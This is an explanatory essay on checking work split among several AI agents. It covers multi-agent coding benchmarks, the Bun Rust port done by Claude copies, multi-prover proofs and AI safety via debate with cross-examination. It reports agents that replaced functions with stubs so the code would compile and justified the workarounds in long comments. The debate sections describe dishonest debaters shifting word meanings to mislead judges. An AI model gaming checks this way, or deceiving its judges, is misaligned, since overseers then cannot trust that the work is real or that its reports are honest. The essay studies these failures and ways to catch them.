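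Most of the damage had other causes, however. The researchers traced 15 breaks in the group runs to an edit in code that all inputs pass through, typically a new error check that also rejected valid input. Only six of the 15 involved editing or calling a subagent's code. Single agents also caused 15 such breaks. A program's parts depend on each other however many agents write it, and a single agent that can see the whole program can still overlook what an edit affects.

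The two collections also show the difference between local checks and integration checks. NL2Repo's hidden tests call each module separately, and after five minutes the groups passed 47% of them while single agents passed 17%. ProgramBench's tests run the whole program, so nothing can pass until an agent has written the file that connects the modules. After five minutes, both the groups and the single agents scored zero.

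### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves, and memory mistakes kept causing leaks and crashes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner had copies of Claude translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many such mistakes. The translation took 11 days and about 50 automated workflows, with as many as 64 copies working at once. Nobody tried the same job with one agent for comparison. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude.

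#### The choice that recurs in every file

A program has to release each piece of memory exactly once, after its last use. In Zig, the programmer writes the code that releases it. In Rust, every value has an owner, and the compiler inserts the release where the owner goes out of scope. The translator therefore has to decide what owns each value, which is often not explicit in the Zig code.

Suppose one file reads data from a network connection and another closes the connection after a timeout. In Rust, the first file could own the connection and lend it to the second. Or the two files could share ownership, with a counter used to release the memory when the last user is finished. Either design is reasonable, but they use different types, so a file written for one won't work with a file written for the other. Bun had 1,448 Zig files, so agents choosing separately would have run into this problem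 often.

Sumner settled such choices before the translation began. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how patterns in Bun's Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the results into a guide called PORTING.md. A workflow then went through every field of every data structure in the program, traced how the code used each one, and proposed how long its memory should last. Two agents checked each proposal, and the results went into a table, LIFETIMES.tsv, which all the translating agents had to follow.

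These two files are a shared specification, and the work of preparing the second was itself split into parts that had to be reconciled. Another round of review compared the guide with the table to remove conflicting advice, and Sumner read both himself. He then tried the procedure on three files before running it on all of them.

Much of the remaining coordination came from the old program. Sumner wanted the Rust code to look as if a machine had transcribed the Zig, with the same architecture and as few changes in behaviour as possible. The names, functions and division into files already existed, so an agent translating one file could predict roughly what the others would produce. The Lua interpreter was written without such a guide to what each module should offer the others.

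#### How the conflicts surfaced

The first conflict came from Git commands rather than Rust. About two minutes into the full run, one agent set unfinished changes aside, another restored them, and a third discarded changes altogether, all in the same folder. Sumner stopped these conflicts by forbidding every Git command except committing specific files and by dividing the agents among four copies of the repository, with 16 agents in each. Conflicts of this kind are the largest category in Li and colleagues' table.

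A second conflict arose because Sumner underestimated the effect of splitting the program into about 100 Rust packages, called crates, to make it compile faster. The Zig code had compiled as one unit, and much of it had circular dependencies, which Rust doesn't allow between crates. Sumner had tried to untangle them beforehand, but not thoroughly enough, so one workflow had to decide where the affected code belonged and another had to move it. Harth's warning that some choices only become apparent well into the work applies here too, even though Sumner had a finished program to plan from.

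Once the circular dependencies were gone, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. The agents hadn't compiled their code as they wrote it, because running dozens of compilations at once would have been too slow. A program sorted the errors by crate and file, and the 64 agents worked through them in teams of four, with one agent writing fixes, two reviewing them and one applying the corrections. Some of the errors were ordinary mistakes or missing code rather than mismatches, but Sumner doesn't say how many.

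#### What the compiler and the tests missed

The compiler checks that the parts fit together but not that they do anything. When the agents were told to get all the crates to compile, they started replacing troublesome functions with stubs, which have the right inputs and outputs but none of the working code. They also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner had the reviewers reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the agents stopped writing stubs within a few hours.

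Other mistakes compiled and looked right. In one, the new code called libuv, a C library, to close a connection to another process. Libuv closes such connections a moment later and then runs a function that releases the memory. The Rust code released the memory straight away, so libuv would have used memory that was already released, and the function would then have released it again. Both sides had a sensible rule for who cleans up, but Rust's compiler can't check what a C library does with memory after receiving it. A reviewing agent that had only the changed lines caught the error, presumably because it had knowledge of how libuv behaves.

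The final check was Bun's own test suite, which contains about a million assertions (tests that a result is as expected). The suite is written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so it could test the Rust version without being translated. Two days after the first full run, failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23, and within a week the suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

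A test suite can catch only the faults its tests check for. The Zig version was tested with the same suite, with a memory-error detector on for every change, yet Sumner opens his account with 13 examples of crashes and leaks that had to be fixed in one recent version. Passing the suite is therefore good evidence that the translation preserves the behaviour the tests cover, weaker evidence that it is free of crashes and leaks, and hardly any evidence about whether people will find the code easy to maintain. By mid-July, Willison (2026) had found the names of 563 Rust source files in the released version of Claude Code, which runs on Bun, so the port was in wide use. That alone doesn't show how many faults remained.

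Anthropic's C compiler project from the same year had a similar advantage. As Lyu and colleagues summarise it, 16 Claude agents working in parallel wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build a bootable version of Linux. With no old source code to transcribe, the agents had more internal choices to make than Bun's translators. But they could compare the compiler's behaviour with that of GCC, an established compiler, and check whether the Linux it built would start.

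### A failed check doesn't choose a side

In one of Li and colleagues' runs, Kimi Code was rebuilding a small Python library for working with files. One subagent wrote a function that returns a file's permissions as an integer. Another wrote the tests and expected the function to return text such as "755". Other functions had mismatches too, and the first run of the assembled tests reported nine failures.

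Neither subagent had made a mistake that it could have found alone, because an integer and a short piece of text are both sensible ways to represent permissions. The failure shows that the function and the test disagree, and changing either would fix it. If the root sends the same error report to both subagents, each may switch to the other's format, and the next run will fail because the formats still don't match.

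A compiler error has the same ambiguity, even though it comes with a line number. If one file passes a jointly owned connection to a function that requires sole ownership, the compiler marks the call, but the mistake may be in the function, which perhaps should not have required sole ownership. Bun's agents could look up the answer in LIFETIMES.tsv or in the old Zig code. A shared specification is therefore also useful after the branches have finished, because it can show which of two conflicting answers departed from it. Without one, the root has to make the choice it failed to make at the start, and by then other code may depend on both versions.

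A trusted replacement for each part also helps developers locate a fault. If a kernel built with a new compiler fails to start, they can build half of its files with GCC and the other half with the new compiler. If this mixed kernel starts, the new compiler probably mishandled the half now built with GCC, and they can divide that half again. This resembles the swapping test for a product described at the start, but it is more informative because one of the two sources is known to be good. When both halves are untested, a swap that fixes the failure shows only that the old combination didn't work.

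### Who checks the whole

Once a test suite exists, checking whether the parts work together takes very little effort. Sumner learned that 972 test files were failing without having to read a million new lines of code. But most tasks don't come with a test suite, so someone has to decide whether the assembled result is good.

If the root reads and judges everything itself, it does the work that splitting was meant to spare it. This is merely expensive for a developer, but it defeats the purpose for an overseer who split the task because the whole was too long or too difficult to judge. The root can instead split the judging among several checkers, but if each checks only one part, their local checks can't enforce a global constraint. The problem returned in the file library, where a branch wrote the tests that were supposed to establish whether the parts fitted together, and those tests contained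 the branch's own unstated choice.

Compilers can split the judging successfully because function signatures turn a requirement on the whole program into requirements on its parts. When the Rust compiler checks a function that calls others, it uses only their signatures, which list their inputs and outputs, and not the code inside them. It can therefore check each function separately, and if every check passes, the types fit throughout the program.

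A travel budget works in much the same way. A checker can add up ten days of spending from one number per day, without reading the itineraries. Such checks take little work because the requirement depends on only a small, known piece of each answer. For resentment scattered through a novel, no such piece is known in advance, so the checker has to read the novel. The same limit explains the stubs and the libuv error, because signatures didn't show whether a function did its job or which side of the boundary with C was responsible for releasing the memory.

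#### When the right answer is available but nobody asks

ProgramBench has a nearly ideal check, because the agent can run the original program on any input and see the right output. But choosing good inputs requires some grasp of the whole program. In the failed solar run, the main agent added a rule that rejected any text string followed by a line break, and so rejected every import statement. The agent then ran 27 checks, all on single-line programs, and all passed. In 14 of the 15 breaks of this kind in group runs, the agent had tested its edit, but not on an input that the edit now rejected.

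Single agents had the same difficulty. Lyu and colleagues read 17 solo runs by GPT-5.6 Sol on hard tasks, and in every one the agent stopped just after a check passed. On skeema, a database tool, the agent's tests had never connected to a working database.

A small experiment with sqlparse, a Python library, suggests that agents do better when they have tests someone else has chosen. The researchers gave the agents 93 of the library's 461 hidden tests and scored them on the rest. The single agent's score rose from 71.5% to 86.7%, and the groups' score rose from 82.0% to about 86.5%. The tests eliminated the gap between the two and raised the single agent's score by more than adding subagents had, though there were only a few runs of each kind.

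#### The large demonstrations

Yan has pointed out that the most impressive demonstrations with many agents, including the C compiler and a web browser, share "a simple, verifiable success criterion" that most real software lacks. Bun's port, which came a few weeks after he wrote this, mostly fits. Its criterion was verifiable but hardly simple, since it consisted of a million assertions that had accumulated around the old program. For both Bun and the compiler, the people who wrote the tests and those who wrote GCC had done much of the work of judging the whole program before the first agent started.

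Such a criterion isn't enough by itself. In Li and colleagues' study, none of the three agents fully rebuilt any of the 50 ProgramBench programs, with or without subagents, although they could always get the right output by running one command. These agents had far less time than those in the two large projects, and the agents working on Bun also had the old source code and a detailed guide.

It is harder to tell whether the criterion is necessary, because Yan's examples are all published projects, and a team can only announce a success that it can demonstrate. Sixteen agents may well have written a good program of a kind that nobody knows how to test, but its owner would have had to read 100,000 lines of code to learn that it was good.

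## Testing two isolated answerers against each other

A checker can sometimes confirm that a long answer is good without reading it, by putting short questions to two people who claim to have the answer and comparing their replies. Complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, have worked out how much such a comparison can prove.

In *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*, Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988) compare the method to questioning two suspects who have prepared a joint alibi but sit in separate rooms and can't predict the questions. In the theory, the suspects are "provers" with unlimited computing power, whom the checker has no reason to trust. They may agree on any strategy beforehand and share a list of random numbers, but once the questioning begins, they can't exchange messages or see each other's questions. Ben-Or and colleagues also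 showed that two provers are enough, because a third doesn't let the checker verify anything it couldn't verify with two.

### The clause-variable game

Suppose the provers claim that a logical formula can be satisfied. The formula has many variables, each true or false, and a list of clauses such as "x is true, or y is true, or z is false". An assignment gives every variable a value, and it satisfies the formula if every clause holds. If there are a million variables, the checker would rather not read the whole assignment.

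Giving each clause to a separate branch and checking its answer only against that clause would prove almost nothing. Seven of the eight ways to set a clause's three variables satisfy it, so every branch can find one that works. The global constraint is that a variable must have the same value in every clause where it appears.

*AM with Multiple Merlins* (Aaronson, Impagliazzo and Moshkovitz, 2014) describes a game that tests this constraint by sampling. The checker picks a clause at random and asks the first prover for the values of its three variables. It then picks one of the three variables at random and asks the second prover for its value, without revealing the clause. The checker accepts if the first prover's values satisfy the clause and the two provers give the same value for the variable both were asked about.

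If the formula can be satisfied, the provers can agree on a satisfying assignment beforehand and pass every time. If it can't, they will sometimes fail. For example, every assignment to x, y and z violates exactly one of the eight possible clauses on those variables, so no assignment satisfies all eight. Suppose the provers agree to call all three variables false, which violates only the clause "x, y or z is true". When the first prover gets that clause, it can claim that x is true. The second prover doesn't know which clause the checker picked and still calls x false. The provers fail if the checker picks that clause and then asks the second prover about x, which has a probability of 1/8 × 1/3 = 1/24.

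The general argument works the same way. The second prover receives only the name of a variable, so its planned replies amount to one assignment for the whole formula. If the plan uses random numbers, it is a mixture of such assignments and can't do better than the best of them. Suppose every assignment leaves at least a fraction *e* of the clauses unsatisfied. With probability at least *e*, the checker then picks a clause that the second prover's assignment violates. If the first prover gives the same values, it fails the clause. If it changes any of them, the checker has at least a one-in-three chance of asking the second prover about a changed variable. The checker therefore catches the provers in each round with probability at least *e*/3.

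With *e* = 0.06, the provers are caught in each round with probability at least 2%. They survive *n* independent rounds with probability at most 0.98ⁿ, which first drops below 1% at *n* = 228. A better analysis could not lower this number in general, because provers who use the best available assignment and change a single value when they have to are caught with probability exactly 2% per round.

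The provers may confer between rounds, as Babai, Fortnow and Lund (1991) point out for a similar test in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*. Each new round uses fresh random questions, so the chance of catching them is at least as high as before, whatever they have learned.

The test is weak when *e* is small. If the best assignment violates only one clause in a million, a round catches the provers with probability one in three million, and the checker needs about 14 million rounds for the same confidence. The PCP theorem, a central result of complexity theory from the early 1990s, removes this problem for logical formulas. It gives a way to rewrite any formula so that either some assignment satisfies all of it or every assignment violates at least a fixed fraction of the clauses. Aaronson and colleagues use a version in which the new formula is only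 moderately longer than the old one. After this rewriting, the number of rounds no longer depends on the length of the formula.

Nobody has a similar procedure for a novel or a travel plan. If two branches' versions of a book differ only in one date, random questions will probably miss the difference.

### Asking all the questions at once

Running 228 rounds in sequence takes a long time, so the checker may want to send each prover all its questions together. The chance of escape then won't necessarily stay at 1%, because each prover sees all of its own questions and its answer to one can depend on the others.

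Holenstein (2006), in *Parallel Repetition*, gives a small game in which this makes a large difference. The checker picks one of the pairs (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) with equal probability and sends the first number to one player and the second to the other. Each player replies with a 0 or a 1. To win when both received 0, exactly one of them must reply 1. If one received 1, the other must reply 0. The players can win at most two times out of three on average, which they can achieve by always replying 0, for example.

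If the checker plays two copies of this game at once, the players can win both with probability 2/3, rather than the 4/9 they would get by playing the copies independently. Each player answers each copy with the number it received in the other. The condition for winning is then the same in both copies, so the players lose each copy as often as before, but they always lose both together.

Theorists first conjectured that if the players' chance of winning one copy of a game is *v*, their chance of winning all *n* copies is at most *v*ⁿ. Games like this one refuted that. In *A parallel repetition theorem*, Raz (1998) proved the weaker result that, for every two-player game the players can't win with certainty, their chance of winning all *n* copies still falls exponentially as *n* grows, but possibly much more slowly than *v*ⁿ.

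Holenstein's version of the theorem has explicit constants, so it can be applied to the example above. With *e* = 0.06, guaranteeing that the chance of escape is at most 1% takes on the order of ten billion questions at once, instead of 228 in sequence. The number actually needed is probably far smaller, since Holenstein didn't try to optimise the constants. Better bounds exist for a class of games that includes this one, but Raz's survey *Parallel Repetition of Two Prover Games* describes a game in that class where repeating in parallel really is much less effective than repeating in sequence.

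Theorists know less about games with more than two players. *Multiplayer Parallel Repetition Is the Same as High-Dimensional Extremal Combinatorics* (2025) calls the general question "wide open". Braverman and Minzer (2026), in *Parallel Repetition for k-Player XOR Games*, have since proved an exponential decline for games in which the checker looks only at the sum of the players' answers, wrapping around at a fixed prime.

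A designer who works with copies of a language model can avoid the problem by having the root start 228 fresh pairs and send each copy a single question, instead of sending all 228 questions to one pair. No copy can then adjust its answer to the other questions, so the rounds are independent even though they run at the same time. This takes 456 short, isolated calls.

### What a weak checker can verify

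Theorists measure the power of this kind of questioning by the hardest problems it can handle. The checker can toss coins, but it is weak in that its running time may grow only polynomially with the length of the question, for example with its square or cube. Exponential growth, such as doubling with every added symbol, is not allowed.

PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Many questions about who wins a board game of limited length belong to it, because a computer can try the lines of play one at a time, reusing the same memory. NEXP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that a computer can check in exponential time. An example is deciding whether a formula with 2³⁰⁰ clauses can be satisfied, given a short program that prints any clause on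 request. The proof is a satisfying assignment, which could have more entries than the visible universe has atoms.

With a single prover, the weak checker can verify "yes" answers to exactly the problems in PSPACE. Babai and colleagues proved that with two isolated provers, it can do so for exactly the problems in NEXP. Theorists write this result as MIP = NEXP, where MIP stands for "multi-prover interactive proofs". Some provers can convince the checker if the true answer is "yes", but if it is "no", even provers with unlimited computing power will almost certainly fail. PSPACE lies inside NEXP, and most theorists believe PSPACE is smaller, though nobody has proved it.

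The second prover makes this difference because a lone prover can adapt each answer to the questions that came before. Babai and colleagues describe a simple way to prevent this, and cross-examination in AI debates borrows it. The checker asks the first prover all its questions, then picks one at random, asks the second prover only that one, and compares the two answers. Because the second prover can't see the other questions, its answer to each possible question is fixed in advance. If the checker asked 100 questions and at least one of the first prover's answers differs from the second prover's fixed answers, the checker has at least a 1% chance of catching it, and can repeat the procedure.

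For a formula with 2³⁰⁰ clauses, sampling clauses isn't enough, because a false claim might violate only one of them. Babai and colleagues therefore have the provers extend the assignment to a polynomial, a function built from additions and multiplications. Two different polynomials of low degree disagree at almost every point, so a prover that hides one violated clause will very likely have to make further false statements, until it makes one the checker can test directly.

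The theorem is about what a checker can verify when suitable provers exist. It doesn't help anyone find the answers, and it applies only to problems with an exact definition of "yes". It does show that isolation can make a checker stronger, whereas in most of the earlier cases isolation led branches to make conflicting choices. The provers avoid such conflicts because they settle everything before the questioning starts.

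### Two honest provers with different right answers

Suppose the formula requires that exactly one of x and y is true. It has two correct assignments, x true and y false or x false and y true. Two honest provers who haven't agreed on one each pick at random. The first prover reports that x is true and y is false, which satisfies the requirement. The second prover's reply contradicts the first prover half the time, whichever variable the checker asks about.

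If the honest provers pick afresh in every round, they have a 99.2% chance of contradicting each other at least once in seven rounds. The colluding provers in the earlier example, whose formula can't be satisfied, may have about an 87% chance of getting through all seven. A checker who treats every mismatch as evidence of a false claim would therefore almost always reject the honest pair and usually accept the dishonest one.

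If each prover instead picks once and keeps to its choice, half of all honest pairs of provers always pass and the other half always fail. Agreement becomes much less likely as the number of independent choices grows. With ten such pairs of variables, there are 1,024 correct assignments, so two provers choosing at random pick the same one with probability 1/1,024.

The test assumes that the two provers have already agreed on which satisfying assignment to use, so a mismatch shows only that they aren't using the same one. There may be no satisfying assignment, one prover may have made a mistake, or both may be answering correctly from different satisfying assignments.

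Letting the provers confer beforehand doesn't weaken the check, because the *e*/3 bound already covers every plan that dishonest provers could make. The branches of a split task can therefore share a specification before the root chooses its test questions, and the test will be just as hard to cheat, as long as the branches can't communicate about the questions themselves.

#### Choosing one answer in advance

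The provers could also avoid conferring by following a rule that picks exactly one correct assignment. If they list the variables alphabetically and put false before true, the first correct assignment in the example has x false and y true. Each prover can work this out separately.

Following such a rule can take a lot of computation. Checking an assignment's clauses is enough to confirm that it is correct, but confirming that it is the first correct one also requires ruling out all the earlier ones. Babai and colleagues faced this problem in their own theorem. Honest provers for a NEXP problem must answer from the same proof, and there may be several. Choosing the alphabetically first proof solves this, but the only provers Babai and colleagues knew to be capable of it were possibly more powerful than a machine that can solve every problem in NEXP.

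*Pseudo-deterministic Proofs* (Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden, 2017) studies the same difficulty in algorithms that make random choices. If two people each use such an algorithm to find a 100-digit prime, both will soon find one, but almost certainly not the same one, since there are about 4 × 10⁹⁷ of them. In such cases, a prover can sometimes convince a weak checker that a solution is both correct and the agreed one. *Doubly-Efficient Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (2019) gives methods that take the checker much less time than it would need to solve the problem alone.

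For primes, the convention "take the smallest" works well in practice because a prime usually turns up within a few hundred numbers of the starting point. But nobody can list the acceptable versions of a novel's chapter or a program's design in order, so a person or model has to set the convention by simply choosing.

#### Settling a choice after a mismatch

After a mismatch, the checker can also settle the disputed choice and test again. In the example, it could tell both provers that x is true, and honest provers would then both answer that y is false. Dishonest provers would gain nothing, because if every assignment violates at least a fraction *e* of the clauses, so does every assignment in which x is true.

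The checker can create a contradiction if it takes settled values from both provers. Suppose a third variable, z, must always equal x. If the checker takes x from the first prover and z from the second, it may fix x as true and z as false, which leaves no correct assignment even though both provers were honest. It can avoid this by always taking the settled values from the same prover, provided that this prover keeps to one assignment.

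### When matching answers are wrong

In the clause-variable game, consistent answers are strong evidence that the formula can be satisfied, because satisfiability only requires that one set of values for the variables fit all the clauses. The checker also tests whether each clause it asks about is satisfied, so the provers can't pass by agreeing on values that violate it. The bound therefore holds however long the provers planned together beforehand.

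Two suspects questioned separately can give matching accounts of being at the cinema, down to the film and the seats, even though they were both at the bank. By questioning them, the police can test whether the story is coherent and whether both suspects know it. To learn whether it is true, the police need outside evidence, such as a ticket or a camera recording.

Honest answerers can make the same mistake without colluding. Suppose two of them each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree on the right answer 81% of the time and on the wrong one 1% of the time, so an answer they agree on has an almost 99% chance of being right. If they always make the same errors, they agree every time but are still right only 90% of the time, so their agreement adds no information. Copies of one language model may be much closer to the second case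 than to the first.

Separate human authors don't guarantee independence either. Engineers have tried to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote when the outputs differ. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested 27 separately written versions of one program and found that they failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Most versions can therefore agree on a wrong output. Voting can also fail when every version is right, because if a problem has several correct outputs, the versions may return different ones and leave no majority.

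## Debaters who change their meaning between branches

In the clause-variable game, the checker picks questions at random. AI safety via debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, relies on a second AI system to find the right questions. Two copies of a model defend different answers to a question that is too hard for the human judge. Each supports its answer with several subclaims, the opponent disputes one, and the next round is only about that subclaim. After a few rounds, the dispute should be about something the judge can check directly. The judge then picks a winner, and training on many verdicts is supposed to teach the model to give answers that survive criticism.

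Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a large change to a program. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value. The code's author traces through the function, and the critic disputes a single step, a call to a library. In the end they disagree only about which version of the library is installed, and the judge can look that up without reading the program.

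The subclaims form a tree like the one in HCH, but a debate follows just one path down it. If every claim splits into ten and the debate lasts six rounds, the judge examines one of a million claims at the bottom. This can be enough if the opponent steers towards a flaw whenever there is one.

It also means the judge never compares two branches. In the earlier cases, workers made conflicting choices because they couldn't see each other's work. A debater writes all its subclaims itself, so it could easily make them consistent. But it can also leave a choice open until it knows which branch the opponent has attacked.

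### Five primes up to 10

In the second half of 2019, Beth Barnes, Christiano, Irving and Long Ouyang tried out debate at OpenAI with people in every role. The debaters argued about tricky questions from the book *Thinking Physics*, which they had studied, in front of judges who found the questions confusing. At first the debaters could write anything, up to 350 characters at a time. Dishonest debaters ignored questions or pretended not to understand them, and even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate couldn't reliably find the right answer. The team therefore introduced rounds, subclaims and written objections. Under these stricter rules, ambiguous words became the main problem.

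The simplest illustration is a debate about how many primes there are up to 20. The dishonest debater says nine, although there are eight. The debate narrows to the primes up to 10, where the dishonest debater says five and the honest one says four (2, 3, 5 and 7). To support the answer of five, the dishonest debater claims there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10.

If the honest debater disputes the count of three, the dishonest one lists 2, 3 and 5. If the honest debater disputes the count of two, the dishonest one lists 5 and 7. The honest debater can then only object that the two counts can't be added because both include 5, and the dishonest one can reply that "between 5 and 10" starts after 5.

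| Meaning of "between" | Three primes between 0 and 5? | Two primes between 5 and 10? | Can the counts be added? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes both ends | Yes | Yes | No, 5 counts twice |
| Includes only the upper end | Yes | No, only 7 | Yes |
| Includes only the lower end | No, only 2 and 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Includes neither end | No, only 2 and 3 | No, only 7 | No, 5 is missing |

No row of the table has three yeses, so the argument fails whatever "between" means. But every column has at least one yes, and a judge who sees only one column can't object to the meaning that produces it. "Between" must mean the same thing throughout the argument, and the judge can't check that from a single column.

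### An iceberg with air in it

An honest debater can point out the problem with "between" in one sentence. This is harder with physical concepts the judge doesn't know well, especially when each statement is limited to about 250 characters.

One physics question was about an iceberg with a large air bubble, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that the water would spill over when the air escaped, because "the iceberg" would sink lower and displace more water. Suppose the iceberg displaces 100 litres of water, 80 with its ice and 20 with the air below the waterline. When the air escapes and water fills the hole, the ice sinks until it displaces 100 litres by itself. The ice now displaces 20 litres more than before, but the whole iceberg, including the air, still displaces 100, so the water level doesn't change.

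If the honest debater disputes that the displacement increases, the dishonest one says that "the iceberg" meant only the ice. If the honest debater disputes that water spills over, the dishonest one says the phrase meant the whole object, because an increase in that object's displacement would raise the water. Filan, who interviewed Barnes about this work, recognised this as the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

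Honest debaters tried explaining to the judge that a word had changed its meaning, but this didn't work reliably. The judge also can't rule against anyone who uses ambiguous terms, because honest debaters can't avoid them either.

### Asking a copy that doesn't know the context

Barnes first wanted debaters to write down in advance every claim they might need. She told Filan in 2021 that this was hopeless because there are far too many possible challenges to prepare for. The shared specification would have been as long as the tree. Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, suggested instead asking a version of the debater that lacks the later information.

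The resulting method is called cross-examination:

1. The system saves a copy of a debater at the moment it makes a claim.
2. Later, the opponent asks this copy what the claim meant. The copy has no information about anything that happened after the claim, so it can't tell which answer would be convenient.
3. The opponent can ask more copies the same question. The copies can't communicate.
4. If they give the same answer, the opponent attacks whichever branch that answer makes false. If they don't, the opponent can quote the contradiction to the judge.

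The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so it costs the judge no time unless someone quotes an answer.

In the debate about primes, the honest debater asks what "between 5 and 10" means in terms of "<", ">" and "=". The answer is greater than 5 and at most 10, which is the second row of the table. The honest debater therefore disputes that there are two primes in that range, and the judge only has to check that 7 is the sole prime there. If the answer had included both ends, the honest debater would have disputed the addition instead.

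The iceberg example works the same way. If the copies say that "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from its displacement to the water level. If they say it includes the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that it sinks lower, because the air escapes instead of sinking.

A debater may also refuse to answer, for instance by saying the question is badly framed. The opponent can then rephrase the question and, if that fails, show the refusal to the judge when the debater later relies on the disputed term. Barnes and her colleagues hoped this would be enough but thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the method.

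#### Questions that honest copies answer differently

An honest debater who has never considered whether "between" includes the ends may also give two different answers. Flagging that debater as dishonest would be the same false alarm as flagging an honest prover who has two correct assignments.

One reader of the team's account suggested a stricter rule, under which a debater loses at once if it and its copy answer a yes-or-no question differently. The same reader noted that an opponent could exploit this rule by asking something so obscure and irrelevant that two honest copies would probably disagree, as people do about whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it.

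Under the team's rules, the judge reads the conflicting answers and can ignore a contradiction that doesn't affect the argument. That should protect honest debaters from silly questions, but only if the judge understands the subject well enough to recognise them. A debater can also reduce the risk by writing its definitions in its notes before the system saves the copy. All the copies then share those definitions, and the opponent's question only tests whether the debater keeps to them.

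### Arguments too large for the judge to read

When a word has two possible meanings, the honest debater could also ask for clarification. Cross-examination matters more when the debate is about an object so large that no description short enough for the judge can specify it exactly.

In the team's example, a machine runs for 2⁴⁰ steps, about a trillion, and the dishonest debater makes a false claim about its final state, meaning the complete contents of its memory. If the judge could read whole states, the dishonest debater would have to give the state at the halfway point, and the honest debater would attack whichever half contained a mistake. After forty halvings, one wrong step would be left.

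If a single state is longer than the whole debate, the dishonest debater can only describe the halfway state vaguely. This does no harm in the opening round, because the initial state and the claimed final state are both exact. The halfway state that follows from the beginning differs in at least one bit from the one that would lead to the claimed end, so the honest debater can ask about that bit and attack the half that the answer makes false. But a round or two later, the states at both ends of the disputed stretch may be vague as well. Huge numbers of midpoints then fit some version of the beginning, and huge numbers fit some version of the end, even if none fits both, so a few questions no longer reveal which half to attack.

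Cross-examination solves this by sending every question to copies of the debater as it was at the start of the debate. The copies' most likely answers for each bit of each state together form one complete, implicit record of the computation. This record starts correctly and ends in a false final state, so it must contain a wrong step. The honest debater can reach that step in forty rounds.

A single step involves only a few bits. If the dishonest debater gives the same bits as the record, the judge sees that the step is wrong. If it changes a bit, the honest debater asks the early copies about that bit. Each copy contradicts the new value with probability greater than one half, so asking seven copies exposes the change more than 99% of the time.

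This argument extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the same gain that a second isolated prover brings in MIP = NEXP. Like the original result for debate, it assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

#### Predicting the other side's answers

The honest debater also has to know where the record goes wrong, but the record contains far more bits than the debater could ever ask about. The team assumed that the debaters know everything about each other because they are copies of one model. The honest debater could then predict what the other side's copies would say, and would need to ask only when it wanted an answer to quote.

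A reader objected that copies don't automatically share what they work out. If two copies of a person race to solve different puzzles, each will concentrate on their own and learn little about the other's, even if both can see both puzzles. A debater may likewise spend its effort on its own case. One proposed solution is to run both debaters on the same network and have them share its intermediate calculations as well as its trained weights. It is not yet known whether this would let one debater predict the other well enough. Such prediction hardly matters in the iceberg example, because the honest debater can ask whether the air counts and then choose what to attack.

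### How far the method was tested

The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. They wrote in 2020 that cross-examination "seems to help in practice" and described several debates where it looked promising, but gave no success rate with or without it. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for the work.

People can't be copied, so the team had to imitate the method. In one version, a debater who gets an unexpected answer to a clarifying question can send the debate back to the relevant round. The other debater then confirms what they meant, and the two replay the debate from there. This works only if debaters act in good faith, because one who is about to lose could keep sending the debate back.

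In another version, each side has two people, and one from each side leaves the room. If debater A suspects that B has changed the meaning of a term, B's absent partner defines it using only what B had written by that point. A's absent partner then guesses which of the two definitions came from B's partner, and A's team wins if the guess is right. The researchers hadn't tested this version. A reader pointed out that blind guessing succeeds half the time, so any team with less than an even chance of convincing the judge, including a dishonest one, should issue a challenge even if it suspects nothing.

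By 2021, Barnes thought the changes to the rules had probably fixed the ambiguity problem. She had spent a long time looking for ways to beat the rules, so her opinion is some evidence that the changes worked. But an AI system trained to win debates would search for such ways much more thoroughly than a few people did.

### Whether penalising inconsistency rewards honesty

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, later defended the idea in an online exchange with a commenter called bhauth. Shah said that results about debate show that, under certain rules, a debater who answers honestly does better than one who doesn't. If inconsistent debaters are penalised, any debater with an honest strategy gains an advantage, so we should expect training to favour honesty.

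Bhauth replied that if you already had an honest strategy, you could ask it directly and skip the debate. Bhauth also saw a conflict between the model's goals of persuading judges and keeping the same position on every sub-argument. It is unclear how to score this consistency. Perhaps every sub-argument should count equally, but several may depend on the same smaller point.

I think Shah is right about the first objection. The argument only requires that the model could learn an honest strategy, even if nobody can identify it yet. The scoring problem is less serious under Barnes and her colleagues' rules, which have no separate score for consistency. Debaters show contradictions to the judge as evidence, and the judge gives a single verdict. But the judge still has to decide how much a contradiction about a minor point matters.

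The honest debater also has an advantage only against lies that need a word to have two meanings. Clarifying questions don't expose a debater who tells the same false story in every branch.

A dishonest debater does best if all its copies choose the same meaning and the opponent fails to predict it. But the opponent is a copy of the same model, so training rewards the model for being predictable to some copies of itself and unpredictable to another. Barnes and her colleagues compared this to rock-paper-scissors played by teams of two. They suspected that the game has no equilibrium, meaning that at least one side could always gain by changing its strategy. If so, training might never settle on a stable strategy.

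They also told judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest. But early in training, both debaters will probably lie at times, and the judge may not reward the one who lies less. One reader thought that the more frequent liar would usually get caught first, which would push the model toward honesty, but that depends on how the judges treat small lies.

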